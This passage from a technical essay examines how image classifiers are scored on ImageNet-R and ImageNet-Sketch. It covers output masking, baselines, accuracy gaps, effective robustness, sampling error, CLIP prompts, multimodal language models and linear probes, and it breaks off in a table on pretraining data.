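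Masking also gives the classifier part of the answer. Picking one of 1,000 equally likely classes takes about 10 bits of information, and knowing that the class is one of a particular 200 supplies 2.3 of them. In most uses nobody would know this. For example, a program that sorts pictures from the web may have to classify cartoons of things outside those 200 classes.

Ordinary ImageNet scoring has the same problem, which weakens the objection. It treats every picture as showing one of 1,000 things, which isn't true of pictures on the web either. Masking is also realistic for some uses. A shop that sells stickers of 200 animals and objects, for example, knows the possible answers when it sorts photographs of its stickers, so it should mask the others.

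Comparing a score with published ImageNet-R results leaves little choice but to mask, because the baseline is masked. But a masked score measures something narrower than most people would assume from "accuracy on renditions". Reporting the unmasked score as well takes almost no extra work, and a list of the outside classes that the classifier chose most often would show whether the difference comes from similar classes, such as Eskimo dog, or unrelated ones, such as radiator.

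A scorer could also mask only the outside classes that are defensible answers for some label, such as "Eskimo dog", "tiger cat" and "teddy bear", and leave "radiator" active. By the same argument as before, the accuracy would have to fall between the unmasked and fully masked ones. But somebody has to write the list, and two research groups would probably write different ones. This mask is also still too crude, because it removes "teddy bear" for every image, including a drawing of a lighthouse. Accepting extra answers separately for each class would fix that, but the list would be longer and leave more room for disagreement.

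## Choosing a baseline and comparing models

Papers on ImageNet-R often report the accuracy gap, a model's accuracy on ordinary photographs minus its accuracy on renditions. The baseline can be the whole ImageNet-1K validation set or only ImageNet-200, the validation photographs of ImageNet-R's 200 classes. For ResNet-50, the gap is 40 percentage points with the whole validation set and 56 with ImageNet-200.

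### Two gaps for every network

Hendrycks and colleagues report the error rates needed to compute both gaps for several networks. These networks date from 2020 or earlier and perform far worse than current models, but the same arithmetic applies to any classifier.

| Network | Error on ImageNet-1K | Error on ImageNet-200 | Error on ImageNet-R | Gap from ImageNet-1K | Gap from ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
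| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 7.9% | 63.9% | 40.0 | 56.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 6.8% | 58.7% | 37.0 | 51.9 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 46.2% | 25.1% | 68.6% | 22.4 | 43.5 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 8.0% | 53.2% | 29.0 | 45.2 |

Adversarial training changes each training image slightly to make the network misclassify it. DeepAugment passes training images through image-processing networks with scrambled weights, which distorts the images in unusual ways. AugMix combines simpler operations, such as shifting an image or reducing its number of colours.

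ImageNet-200 is a better baseline for ImageNet-R than ImageNet-1K because it has the same classes and both accuracies come from masked outputs. Extra lookalike classes and the lack of a mask lower accuracy on ImageNet-1K, so the gap between it and ImageNet-R is smaller for reasons unrelated to renditions. Anyone who scores ImageNet-R without a mask should also score ImageNet-200 without one. For ImageNet-Sketch, the right baseline is all of ImageNet-1K.

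The two baselines give the same order for these four networks, but they can give different orders for networks whose gaps are closer. From ImageNet-200, the gap is 51.3 points for ResNeXt-101, a large relative of ResNet, and 51.8 for a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix. From ImageNet-1K, the gaps are 36.8 and 36.4, so the ResNet-50 has the smaller gap.

The gaps in published tables are also worth recomputing. In one table, Hendrycks and colleagues list a gap of 55.1 points for a version of DeepAugment with errors of 7.9% and 60.3%, which differ by 52.4 points.

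### The smallest gap and the highest error

A classifier can have a small gap because its error is high on both test sets, and one that guesses at random would have a gap of zero. The adversarially trained network has the smallest gap in the table with either baseline, but also the highest error on ImageNet-R. Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's error by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and by 17.2 points on the ImageNet-200 photographs, so the gap shrank by 12.5 points.

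A gap is informative only alongside the accuracies it is calculated from. Even a very good classifier may not reach a gap of zero, because some renditions are mislabeled.

Some papers divide the gap by the accuracy on photographs to get the relative drop. ResNet-50 falls from 92.1% to 36.1%, a gap of 56.0 points and a relative drop of 60.8%. Dividing makes some allowance for weak classifiers, which have less accuracy to lose. But the choice of baseline is an even bigger problem for the relative drop than for the gap. ResNet-152 has a smaller relative drop than the adversarially trained network when measured from ImageNet-200 (55.7% against 58.1%), but a larger one when measured from ImageNet-1K (47.3% against 41.6%).

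### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed comparing a model with other models of similar accuracy. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers and found that accuracy on ordinary photographs usually predicts accuracy on a shifted test set quite well. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model $f$ beats that prediction:

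$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy on ordinary photographs, $\text{acc}_2$ is the accuracy on the shifted set, and $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy expected from a standard model with the same $\text{acc}_1$. Standard models are networks trained only on ImageNet-1K with no technique aimed at robustness. To estimate $\beta$, Taori and colleagues converted each accuracy $a$ of these models to log-odds, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, because this gave the straightest trend, and then fitted a line.

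One of their examples is EfficientNet-L2, a very large network that also learned from 300 million extra images. It gets 88.3% on ImageNet-1K. On ImageNetV2, the set of new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected, the trend line predicts a loss of 8.6 points for a network this accurate, which would leave 79.7%. EfficientNet-L2 lost only 7.5 points and got 80.8%. Its effective robustness is

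$$80.8 - 79.7 = 1.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

For test sets with fewer classes than ImageNet, Taori and colleagues compute $\text{acc}_1$ only on validation photographs of those classes. For ImageNet-R this means ImageNet-200, while ImageNet-Sketch needs no restriction. They also redrew their main plots with accuracy on the full validation set and concluded that the restriction didn't skew their results.

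A rough version for ImageNet-R needs only a few published error rates. Fitting a line to six ordinary ResNets and ResNeXts gives

$$\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} = 1.146\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x} - 3.384$$

where $x$ is the accuracy on ImageNet-200. The network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has $x = 0.92$, so its log-odds are 2.442. The right-hand side is then −0.585, which corresponds to an accuracy of 35.8%. The network actually gets 46.8%, so its effective robustness is 11.0 points. Taori and colleagues report 10.2 for the same network, using many more standard models.

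Repeating the calculation with accuracies on ImageNet-1K hardly changes the result:

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-R | Effective robustness, from ImageNet-200 | Effective robustness, from ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 41.3% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 31.4% | 20.8 | 21.1 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 46.8% | 11.0 | 11.3 |

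For the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, the gap differs by 16 points between the two baselines, but effective robustness differs by only 0.3. Changing the baseline also changes the gaps of the ordinary networks, so most of the effect cancels out.

The figure of about 21 for adversarial training is quite uncertain because it relies on extending the line far beyond the data used to fit it. The six ordinary networks all have between 92% and 94% accuracy on ImageNet-200, while the adversarially trained one has 75%. Adding three more networks that Taori and colleagues also count as standard cuts the figure to about 13, but only lowers the figure for DeepAugment and AugMix from 11.0 to 10.0.

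Like the gap, effective robustness can be high for a network that is worse than ResNet-50 on both photographs and renditions. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the shifted test set compared with the same network without the technique. It is −4.7 points for adversarial training and +10.7 for DeepAugment and AugMix. A useful technique should be positive on both measures, and some forms of adversarial training are. A network that combined adversarial training with denoising layers had an effective robustness of 22.7 on ImageNet-R and a relative robustness of 5.7.

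Someone who wants to sort cartoons should pick the classifier with the highest accuracy on cartoons. Effective robustness is useful for finding out whether a training method helps with renditions beyond making the network better in general. I can't think of a purpose for which the relative drop would be the best measure.

### ImageNet-R against ImageNet-Sketch

ResNet-50 gets 36.1% on ImageNet-R and, according to the ImageNet-Hard paper, 22.9% on ImageNet-Sketch. With the right baseline for each set, the gaps are similar, at 56.0 points for ImageNet-R and about 53 for ImageNet-Sketch, so the lower score on ImageNet-Sketch doesn't show that sketches are harder than renditions in general. Using ImageNet-1K as the baseline for both reduces the ImageNet-R gap to 40.0 points, which makes sketches look much harder.

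The number of classes probably explains much of the difference in accuracy. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, the 2025 study with the small ImageNet-R test, uses 100 classes from each dataset. ResNet-50 gets 44.0% on the ImageNet-R subset and 45.5% on the ImageNet-Sketch subset, so the 13-point difference disappears. This isn't a clean comparison either, because the two subsets use different classes.

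ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch share up to about 10,100 drawings, and a plain average of the two scores counts each one twice. At that maximum, the shared drawings would make up 27% of the average, although they cover fewer than 200 classes. A model can also be marked right on one copy of a drawing and wrong on the other, because the mask applies only to ImageNet-R.

The two sets' labels also went through different checks, so a one-point drop on one set is not equivalent to a one-point drop on the other. It is better to report the two scores separately, each with its own baseline.

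### Averaging over images or classes

The uneven class sizes in ImageNet-R affect the gap as well as the score. If class $c$ has $n_c$ images and accuracy $a_c$, the two possible averages over $C$ classes and $N$ images are

$$A_{\text{images}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c n_c a_c \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_{\text{classes}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c a_c$$

and the difference between them is

$$A_{\text{images}} - A_{\text{classes}} = \frac{r\, s_n s_a}{\bar{n}}$$

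where $s_n$ and $s_a$ are the standard deviations of class size and class accuracy, $r$ is the correlation between them, and $\bar{n}$ is the average class size. The averages agree if large classes are no easier or harder than small ones. Suppose class sizes vary by 80 images around the mean of 150, accuracies vary by 25 points, and the correlation is 0.2. (Only the mean is a real figure.) The average over images is then 2.7 points higher. I'd guess that the real correlation is positive, since popular subjects are probably easier to recognise.

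ImageNet-200 has 50 photographs per class, so its accuracy is the same whether averaged over images or over classes. ImageNet-R's average over images gives more weight to its larger classes, so subtracting it from the ImageNet-200 accuracy compares two different mixtures of objects. Averaging over classes for both datasets would fix this, but comparisons with published ImageNet-R accuracies should still use the average over images.

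### Sampling error

If a classifier gets a share $p$ of $n$ images right, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.3 points on ImageNet-R's 30,000 images and 0.2 on ImageNet-Sketch. The true accuracy will usually lie within two standard errors of the measured one. Taori and colleagues plot wider, 99.5% confidence intervals, which would extend about 0.8 points either way at 50% accuracy on ImageNet-R.

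A gap has a larger error than a single accuracy because it combines the errors of two accuracies. For ResNet-50's gap from ImageNet-200, the error is about 0.4 points. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that self-attention, a design that helps a network relate distant parts of an image, widens the gap. In their main table, the gap rises from 56.0 to 56.2 points, which could easily be chance. Their supplementary results are more convincing, because adding a different kind of self-attention to three larger networks widened the gap by 0.7, 1.5 and 2.5 points.

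Comparisons between two models can be more precise than this suggests if both take the test on the same images. Images that both get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference between them. If exactly one model is right on a share $d$ of the images, and their accuracies differ by $\delta$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n}}$$

AlexNet and PAR were the two networks in the original ImageNet-Sketch experiments, and exactly one of them correctly classified 2,715 of the drawings. Their accuracies differ by 1.0 points, with a standard error of 0.10. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.21. Computing the 0.10 figure requires each model's results on individual images, which few papers publish.

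These formulas only cover the uncertainty from the choice of test images. Retraining the network from a different random initialization would also change its score a little. If the 200 classes are meant to represent objects in general, the uncertainty is much larger. With a standard deviation of 25 points across class accuracies, as in the invented example, the standard error would be $25/\sqrt{200} \approx 1.8$ points.

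### Ten images per class

The 2025 study uses small test sets because classifiers built from image generators are slow. For example, a visual autoregressive (VAR) model, which generates an image in steps from coarse to fine, classifies a picture by computing its likelihood under each class and picking the class with the highest. With 1,000 renditions, the standard error at 50% accuracy is 1.6 points, more than five times that of the full set.

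The study's lists of WordNet IDs show that only 12 of the 100 ImageNet-R classes it tests are in ImageNet-100, although it describes all 100 as the overlap between the two datasets. Only 19 of ImageNet-R's full 200 classes are in ImageNet-100. ResNet-50's 91.9% on the ImageNet-100 photographs is therefore not a same-class baseline for its 44.0% on the renditions, and subtracting one from the other doesn't give a meaningful gap.

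Some of the study's smaller differences amount to only a few images. ResNet-18 beats the larger ResNet-34 on ImageNet-R by 0.3 points, or three images. The study also reports that an extra training step, meant to make the VAR model depend more on the class, slightly reduces accuracy on sketches. In one comparison, accuracy falls from 36.0% to 34.8%, a difference of 12 drawings. The standard error of that difference is about 2 points if the scores are independent. In a second comparison, where both versions average over several slightly altered copies of each image, accuracy falls by 4.4 points. This is better evidence, though the fall is still only about two standard errors.

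Larger differences are more reliable. A classifier built from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, gets 53.7% of the 1,000 sketches right, 8.2 points more than ResNet-50. That difference of 82 drawings is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Does data augmentation help?

Data augmentation means training a network on altered copies of its training images, as AugMix and DeepAugment do. In 2020, two groups disagreed about whether it helps with natural distribution shifts, meaning test images that nobody has altered. An early version of the paper by Taori and colleagues concluded that it mostly doesn't. Hendrycks and colleagues presented their ImageNet-R results as clear evidence that it can.

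The table below shows the improvement over plain ResNet-50 in percentage points. Style Transfer repaints training photographs in the style of artworks. Effective robustness again comes from the line through six networks, with ImageNet-200 as the baseline.

| Augmentation | Fall in ImageNet-R error | Fall in gap from ImageNet-200 | Fall in gap from ImageNet-1K | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
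| Style Transfer | 5.4 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 8.7 |
| AugMix | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| DeepAugment | 6.1 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 10.7 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 11.0 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together improve ResNet-50 by about 11 points on every measure, so the choice of baseline can't explain the result. Taori and colleagues also found substantial effective robustness for the combination when they added ImageNet-R to their own tests. In July 2020, the abstract of their paper, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, reported "little to no transfer" from robustness on altered images to robustness on natural shifts. By September, the wording was "often little to no transfer".

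The case for AugMix alone is weaker. AugMix also improves ResNet-50 on photographs, and an ordinary network with the same improvement would be expected to gain about 3 of the 5 points on renditions. The remaining 1.9 points are not much more than the scatter of the ordinary networks, two of which are 1.5 points from the line.

DeepAugment has the lowest error of the three single methods, and Hendrycks and colleagues call it the best standalone method. With either baseline, however, Style Transfer has a smaller gap and higher effective robustness than DeepAugment. Its gap is smaller partly because it makes the network slightly worse on photographs.

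Augmentation doesn't help with all natural shifts, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that it does. When they trained ResNet-50 on photographs of shopfronts in North America and tested it on photographs of shopfronts in France, its error was 56.7%. AugMix lowered the error to 55.4%, but DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. On photographs of clothing with changes such as size and viewpoint, DeepAugment raised the average score from 55.1 to 56.3, but it raised the score on the usual kind of photograph more, from 77.6 to 79.7. Taori and colleagues found no effective robustness from DeepAugment on ImageNetV2 or on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in varied scenes.

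How well robustness to artificial distortions predicts robustness on ImageNet-R depends on which models are included. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 across all the non-standard models they tested, but 0.76 when they left out adversarially trained models and models trained on extra data. A test on distorted photographs is therefore a reasonable first guide to which augmentation methods will do well on ImageNet-R.

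## Scoring models that have no fixed 1,000-class output

The comparisons so far assume a classifier with one logit for each ImageNet-1K class, but many newer models don't have these outputs. CLIP compares images with text, GPT-4o writes text, and DINOv3 turns an image into a list of numbers without class labels. To test these models on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, evaluators have to supply the class names or train an extra layer, and how they do either affects the score.

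### Matching pictures to names

CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that does the same for text. According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, the training task was to find the text that belonged to each image among 32,768 candidates from the internet. After training, an image's vector is usually closer to the vector of a sentence that describes it than to the vectors of other sentences.

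Zero-shot classification uses this to recognise classes without training on labelled examples of them:

1. Put each class name into a prompt, such as "a photo of a tabby".
2. Compute a text vector $t_k$ for each prompt and an image vector $v$ for the picture, and scale them all to length 1.
3. Give each class the score $s_k = 100\, v \cdot t_k$.
4. Predict the class with the highest score.

The product $v \cdot t_k$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is highest when they point in the same direction. The factor of 100 affects the model's confidence but not the order of the classes.

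Suppose the cartoon cat from the first section has a cosine of 0.29 with "a photo of a tiger cat", 0.28 with "a photo of a tabby" and 0.25 with "a photo of a comic book". The scores are 29, 28 and 25. Softmax turns them into about 72%, 27% and 1%. These are the same probabilities as for the logits of 9, 8 and 5, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

The program needs to compute the text vectors only once. Together they work like the last layer of an ordinary classifier, except that the weights come from class names instead of labelled photographs.

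### A shorter list of names works like a mask

A scorer can give CLIP all 1,000 ImageNet-1K names or only the 200 in ImageNet-R. The score $s_k$ depends on the image and the prompt for class $k$, and on nothing else. Deleting 800 names therefore leaves the other 200 scores exactly as they were, and the prediction is

$$\hat{y}_S = \arg\max_{k \in S} \; 100\, v \cdot t_k$$

where $S$ is again the set of 200 classes. This is the same as computing all 1,000 scores and masking 800 of them. The proof that masking never lowers accuracy applies here too, and so do the warnings about comparing masked scores with unmasked ones.

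There seems to be no published measurement of how much masking improves CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-R, but OpenAI's results on another task suggest how much the number of candidate labels can matter. When naming celebrities in photographs, CLIP was right 59.2% of the time with 100 candidate names and 43.3% with 1,000. The two tests may have used pictures of different people, so the longer list may not explain the whole 16-point difference.

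The equivalence holds only if the 200 prompts stay the same. Switching to the everyday names in ImageNet-R, such as "duck" for "drake", changes some of the text vectors as well as the number of classes, so accuracy can fall as well as rise. The same is true of methods that train the prompt's wording on the listed classes, because a different list leads to a different prompt.

### Zero-shot CLIP against ResNet-101

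In 2021, CLIP's developers compared their best model with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet-1K:

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |

These scores are now old, but they changed what people expected from the two test sets. The accuracy gap on sketches was 51.0 points for ResNet-101 and 16.0 for CLIP. No augmentation method from the previous section brings the gap close to CLIP's, although the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had looked impressive a year earlier.

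ResNet-101 was almost certainly masked to the 200 ImageNet-R classes, because its score of 37.7% lies between the masked scores of ResNet-50 (36.1%) and ResNet-152 (41.3%). It is therefore very unlikely that CLIP had the unfair advantage of choosing among 200 names while ResNet-101 chose among 1,000 outputs. If only CLIP was unmasked, it had the harder task, and masking would have increased its lead by at most 11.1 points, its entire error. On ImageNet-Sketch, both models had to choose among all 1,000 classes, so neither had this advantage.

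CLIP's developers also tested the model with each dataset's own class names, which matters when a dataset's categories don't match ImageNet's. For example, YouTube-BB, a set of video frames, has a "person" class, but the closest ImageNet-1K classes are baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. Using the dataset's own names raised CLIP's accuracy by 26.9 points on YouTube-BB, 8.3 on ImageNet-Vid (another video set) and 2.3 on ObjectNet, but did not change it on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch.

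Going from 1,000 names to 200 would almost certainly have changed the accuracy on ImageNet-R at least slightly. Since the reported change is zero, either the list already had 200 names, or nobody made a new list for ImageNet-R because its classes are ImageNet classes anyway. Either way, the zero does not show that names like "duck" and "scarf" would make no difference.

CLIP's robustness probably comes from its training data rather than from being scored by name. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) compares CLIP models with different training data on five shifted versions of ImageNet. Models trained on large web collections were the most robust. Models trained on ImageNet-Captions, which pairs ImageNet photographs with captions, were also scored by name, but they had no effective robustness and typically lost more than half of their ImageNet accuracy. The next section discusses whether the training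 data already contained renditions, which matters a great deal.

### Prompts and class names

A bare class name such as "crane" can be ambiguous, and CLIP has no other information about which class is meant. CLIP's developers found that putting "a photo of a" in front of the name raised accuracy on ImageNet-1K by 1.3 points. Averaging the text vectors of 80 different prompts for each class added another 3.5 points.

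The 80 prompts help more on renditions than on ImageNet-1K. In 2022, Manli Shu and colleagues tested a smaller CLIP model with the single prompt "a photo of a" and with the 80 prompts. The larger set raised accuracy from 66.7% to 68.3% on ImageNet-1K, from 74.0% to 77.7% on ImageNet-R, and from 46.1% to 48.2% on ImageNet-Sketch. The 3.7-point gain on ImageNet-R came from changing only the prompts, and it is more than half the gain DeepAugment achieved by retraining a network.

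The wording of the prompts helps explain this. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduces an image–text model from Meta, lists similar prompts for ImageNet, including "a sketch of a", "a tattoo of a", "the origami", "the embroidered", "graffiti of a", "the toy" and "a rendition of a". These are close to the style words that Hendrycks and colleagues used to search for images. A model scored with this list hasn't trained on labelled renditions for the task, but whoever wrote the prompts knew what kinds of picture to expect.

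It may seem surprising that telling the model about the style doesn't help even more. Suppose that changing "photo" to "sketch" added the same vector $d$ to every text vector. Then

$$v \cdot (t_k + d) = v \cdot t_k + v \cdot d$$

and every class would gain the same amount, so the ranking would stay the same. The wording affects accuracy only if it changes some classes more than others. "Comic book" is a plausible example. With "a photo of a", it may be the only name on the list that accounts for the black outlines of a cartoon. With "a cartoon of a", every name accounts for them, and "comic book" loses its advantage.

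Some papers use a different prompt for each test set. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses "This is a photo of a" for ImageNet and "This is a sketch of a" for ImageNet-Sketch. This is reasonable if the goal is to classify images already known to be sketches. But it makes the accuracy gap between the two test sets harder to interpret, because the prompt changes along with the images. The gap will probably be smaller than it would be with one prompt for both.

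OpenAI's *Prompts for Image Classification* points to a single notebook for the prompts for ImageNet and its shifted versions. This suggests CLIP's 60.2% on ImageNet-Sketch didn't depend on a special sketch prompt.

Rewriting the class names also helps. For example, OpenAI's list has "kite (bird of prey)" instead of "kite". Together, the changes raised the ImageNet accuracy of one small CLIP model by 1.5 points. The changes came from trial and error on the classes with the lowest accuracy, so the procedure used some labelled photographs.

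Several ImageNet-R classes deserve the same treatment, such as the scarves that ImageNet calls "stole". Writing "scarf" in the prompt would probably help an image–text model, but an ImageNet-trained classifier can't benefit. Part of the classifier's disadvantage would then come from the label rather than the style of the picture.

### Giving a generative model the list

The most direct way to test a generative model that answers in words, such as GPT-4o, is to list the class names in the prompt and ask it to choose one. Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, with a list of "all possible classes". They sent 100 images at a time and asked for all the answers together, so they didn't have to repeat the list for each image. For each model, they used whichever of several prompts had done best on a small validation set.

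| Model | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 84.4% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8% | 82.1% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.9% | 71.4% | 57.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 70.4% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 55.5% | 66.3% | 51.2% |
| o4-mini | 55.9% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% |
| OpenCLIP H (zero-shot) | 84.4% | 93.8% | 73.2% |

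All of the generative models in this table are out of date, and there don't seem to be published scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch for the strongest models of 2026. OpenCLIP beats them all on all three sets, but that doesn't mean it is better at recognizing images, because the tasks differed. OpenCLIP only has to compare an image with one name at a time, whereas the generative models had to find the right name in a long list and keep track of 100 images.

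On 500 ImageNet photographs, o4-mini's accuracy fell substantially as the number of images per request grew, while the accuracy of two related models, o1 and o3, rose. So o4-mini's 56.1% on ImageNet-R partly measures how well it handles large batches, and probably understates how well it recognises a single picture.

Ramachandran and colleagues don't report whether the list for ImageNet-R had 200 or 1,000 class names, or how they matched the answers to the labels. Six of the seven generative models scored higher on ImageNet-R than on ordinary photographs. This would be easier to explain if the list had 200 names, but it doesn't prove that, because the 200 classes may also be easier than the full 1,000.

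With a generative model, you can't work out one score from the other by masking. The model reads all the names together, so its answer can depend on every name in the list and on their order. Deleting 800 names could therefore turn a correct answer into a wrong one. This is probably rare, and a shorter list should help on average, but the proof no longer rules it out. A scorer who wants both accuracies has to run the model twice.

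The scores for the more expensive models, o1 and o3, come from only 1,000 images per dataset. On the ImageNet-R sample, o3 got 87.2% and GPT-4o got 86.2%, a difference of ten images. Each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so this difference doesn't show which model is better at classifying renditions. On the ImageNet-Sketch sample, o3 led by 3.0 points, which is stronger evidence but still less than two standard errors of the difference if the scores are independent.

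### Multiple choice and free answers

Some models, such as PaliGemma 2, can't take a prompt that lists 1,000 names. One alternative is to ask a multiple-choice question with the correct name and a few wrong ones.

Random wrong answers make such a test far too easy. Suppose a model would rank the correct class tenth out of 1,000, and the question offers it along with three other classes picked at random. The model answers correctly unless one of the three is among the nine classes it prefers. The probability of a correct answer is

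$$\frac{990}{999} \times \frac{989}{998} \times \frac{988}{997} \approx 97\%$$

so a model with a top-1 accuracy of zero could score 97%. (This assumes that the model's preferences don't depend on the other options.) Choosing similar classes as the wrong answers makes the test harder, but then the score depends on who chose them.

The other solution is to ask the model what the picture shows without giving it the options. The scorer then has to match the answer to a label, for example when the model answers "a corgi" for a cartoon of a Pembroke corgi.

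- An exact comparison with "Pembroke" marks the answer wrong.
- A search for "corgi" in the full ImageNet-1K names finds both the Pembroke and the Cardigan Welsh corgi, so the scorer needs a rule for ties.
- A text encoder, such as the text half of CLIP, can compare the answer with every class name and pick the closest. It will probably pick one of the two corgis, but which one depends on the encoder.

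With the 200 names of ImageNet-R, the last two rules should both give "Pembroke", since the Cardigan isn't on the list. A shorter list doesn't always remove the ambiguity, since "poodle" still fits two of the classes.

Masking works normally again when the model answers freely, without seeing the class names, and a text encoder then compares its answer with each name separately. The proof therefore holds, and the scorer can compute both accuracies from the same answers.

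*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) compares these ways of scoring on ImageNet-1K photographs and argues that differences in scoring explain why earlier studies disagreed about how good generative models are. Multiple-choice scores were inflated because the wrong options were too easy to rule out. Free answering scored lower than the other methods only because the answers were poorly matched to classes. The choice of text encoder, the batch size and the order of the images also changed the scores substantially. None of these experiments used renditions, but there's no obvious reason the problems would go away with drawings.

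Models also sometimes give an answer that isn't on the list. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* criticises discarding such answers. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 images right, picks a wrong name for 150 and writes something outside the list for 50. Counting the 50 as wrong gives 80.0%. Leaving them out of the total gives 84.2%, and matching them to the closest name gives between 80% and 85%. Differences this large could change the order of several models in the table above.

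### Linear probes and recent scores

Some image models are trained on images alone, without class names. To test one, researchers usually train a linear probe, a single new layer with 1,000 outputs, on ImageNet-1K while the rest of the network stays fixed. The result is an ordinary classifier, so label mapping and masking work as before.

*DINOv3* (2025) introduces a model of this type from Meta and compares it with others by the same procedure:

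| Model | Learned from | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder (G) | images and text | 89.3% | 92.2% | 71.9% |
| SigLIP 2 (g) | images and text | 89.1% | 92.2% | 71.8% |
| DINOv3 (7B) | images | 88.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% |
| DINOv2 (g) | images | 87.3% | 81.1% | 65.4% |
| Web-DINO (7B) | images | 85.9% | 75.6% | 64.0% |
| Franca (g) | images | 84.8% | 67.6% | 49.5% |

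DINOv3's developers measured all six rows' scores with linear probes. The table in *DINOv3* doesn't state whether the ImageNet-R scores are masked. It also lists a score of 94.3% on ImageNet-R for ViT-22B, a very large classifier trained on labelled images, but warns that the protocol for that model was slightly different and the numbers aren't directly comparable.

The top three models all score higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-1K. Using ImageNet-1K as the baseline gives DINOv3 an accuracy gap of −2.7 points, which would imply that it recognises paintings and toys more accurately than photographs. The right baseline is ImageNet-200, on which DINOv3 would very likely score higher than on ImageNet-R. Franca is only 3.6 points behind DINOv3 on photographs but 23.5 behind on renditions, so accuracy on photographs is still a poor guide to accuracy on renditions.

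A model's linear-probe and zero-shot scores aren't interchangeable. CLIP's developers trained a linear probe on their best model and compared it with the zero-shot version. The probe scored 9.2 points higher on ImageNet-1K, at 85.4%, but 4.7 points lower on ImageNet-R, at about 84.2%, and 2.8 points lower on ImageNet-Sketch, at about 57.4%.

The choice between zero-shot and linear-probe scoring can change how much progress there seems to have been since 2021. DINOv3's gap on sketches is 17.1 points with a linear probe. CLIP's was 28.0 with a linear probe, so the like-for-like comparison shows an improvement of about 11 points. Comparing DINOv3 with zero-shot CLIP, whose gap was 16.0, would suggest no progress.

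The same caution applies to Perception Encoder, whose 92.2% in the table comes from a probe trained on photographs. A zero-shot score with the prompts quoted earlier could be several points higher or lower.

### Training on part of ImageNet-R

Many ImageNet-R results come from papers on class-incremental learning, in which a model learns a few classes at a time and should not forget the earlier ones. The usual benchmark, Split ImageNet-R, divides the 30,000 images into 24,000 for training and 6,000 for testing. The model learns the 200 classes in groups, for example ten groups of 20.

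A model trained on the 24,000 training renditions in Split ImageNet-R faces little distribution shift on the 6,000 test renditions. Its score measures how well it learns and remembers classes of renditions, rather than how well it recognises renditions after training on photographs. Scores on Split ImageNet-R are therefore barely comparable with scores on the full ImageNet-R set.

The number of possible answers also grows during the test, from 20 classes after the first group to 200 at the end. Many papers report the average accuracy over all stages, which is usually higher than the final accuracy because the early stages are easier. Even the final accuracy isn't directly comparable with the scores above, because it is measured on a fifth of the images, using a model trained on the rest.

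## Checking for renditions and test images in the training data

CLIP's lead over ResNet-101 on renditions may depend on its training data. Most of the images in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch come from Flickr and Google, and CLIP was also trained on images from the web and their accompanying text. A search for "sketch of goldfish" presumably finds a drawing because the text around it mentions a goldfish. If CLIP's training data includes that drawing and text, it includes a test image paired with the name of its class.

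Training data can overlap with a test set in two ways. The data may contain the test images themselves, or copies that differ only by a small shift or crop, in which case the model may answer correctly from memory. The data may instead contain many other renditions, from which the model learns what cartoons and tattoos look like. It still has to recognise the object, but the test no longer measures how well it handles an unfamiliar kind of picture.

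### Pretraining on Instagram

Hendrycks and colleagues met this problem as soon as they had built ImageNet-R. Some of their networks trained on a larger dataset before training on ImageNet-1K:

| Network | Earlier training | Error on ImageNet-200 | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21K, about 14 million images | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | none | 6.2% | 57.5% |
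| ResNeXt-101 | Instagram, about 1 billion images | 4.1% | 24.2% |

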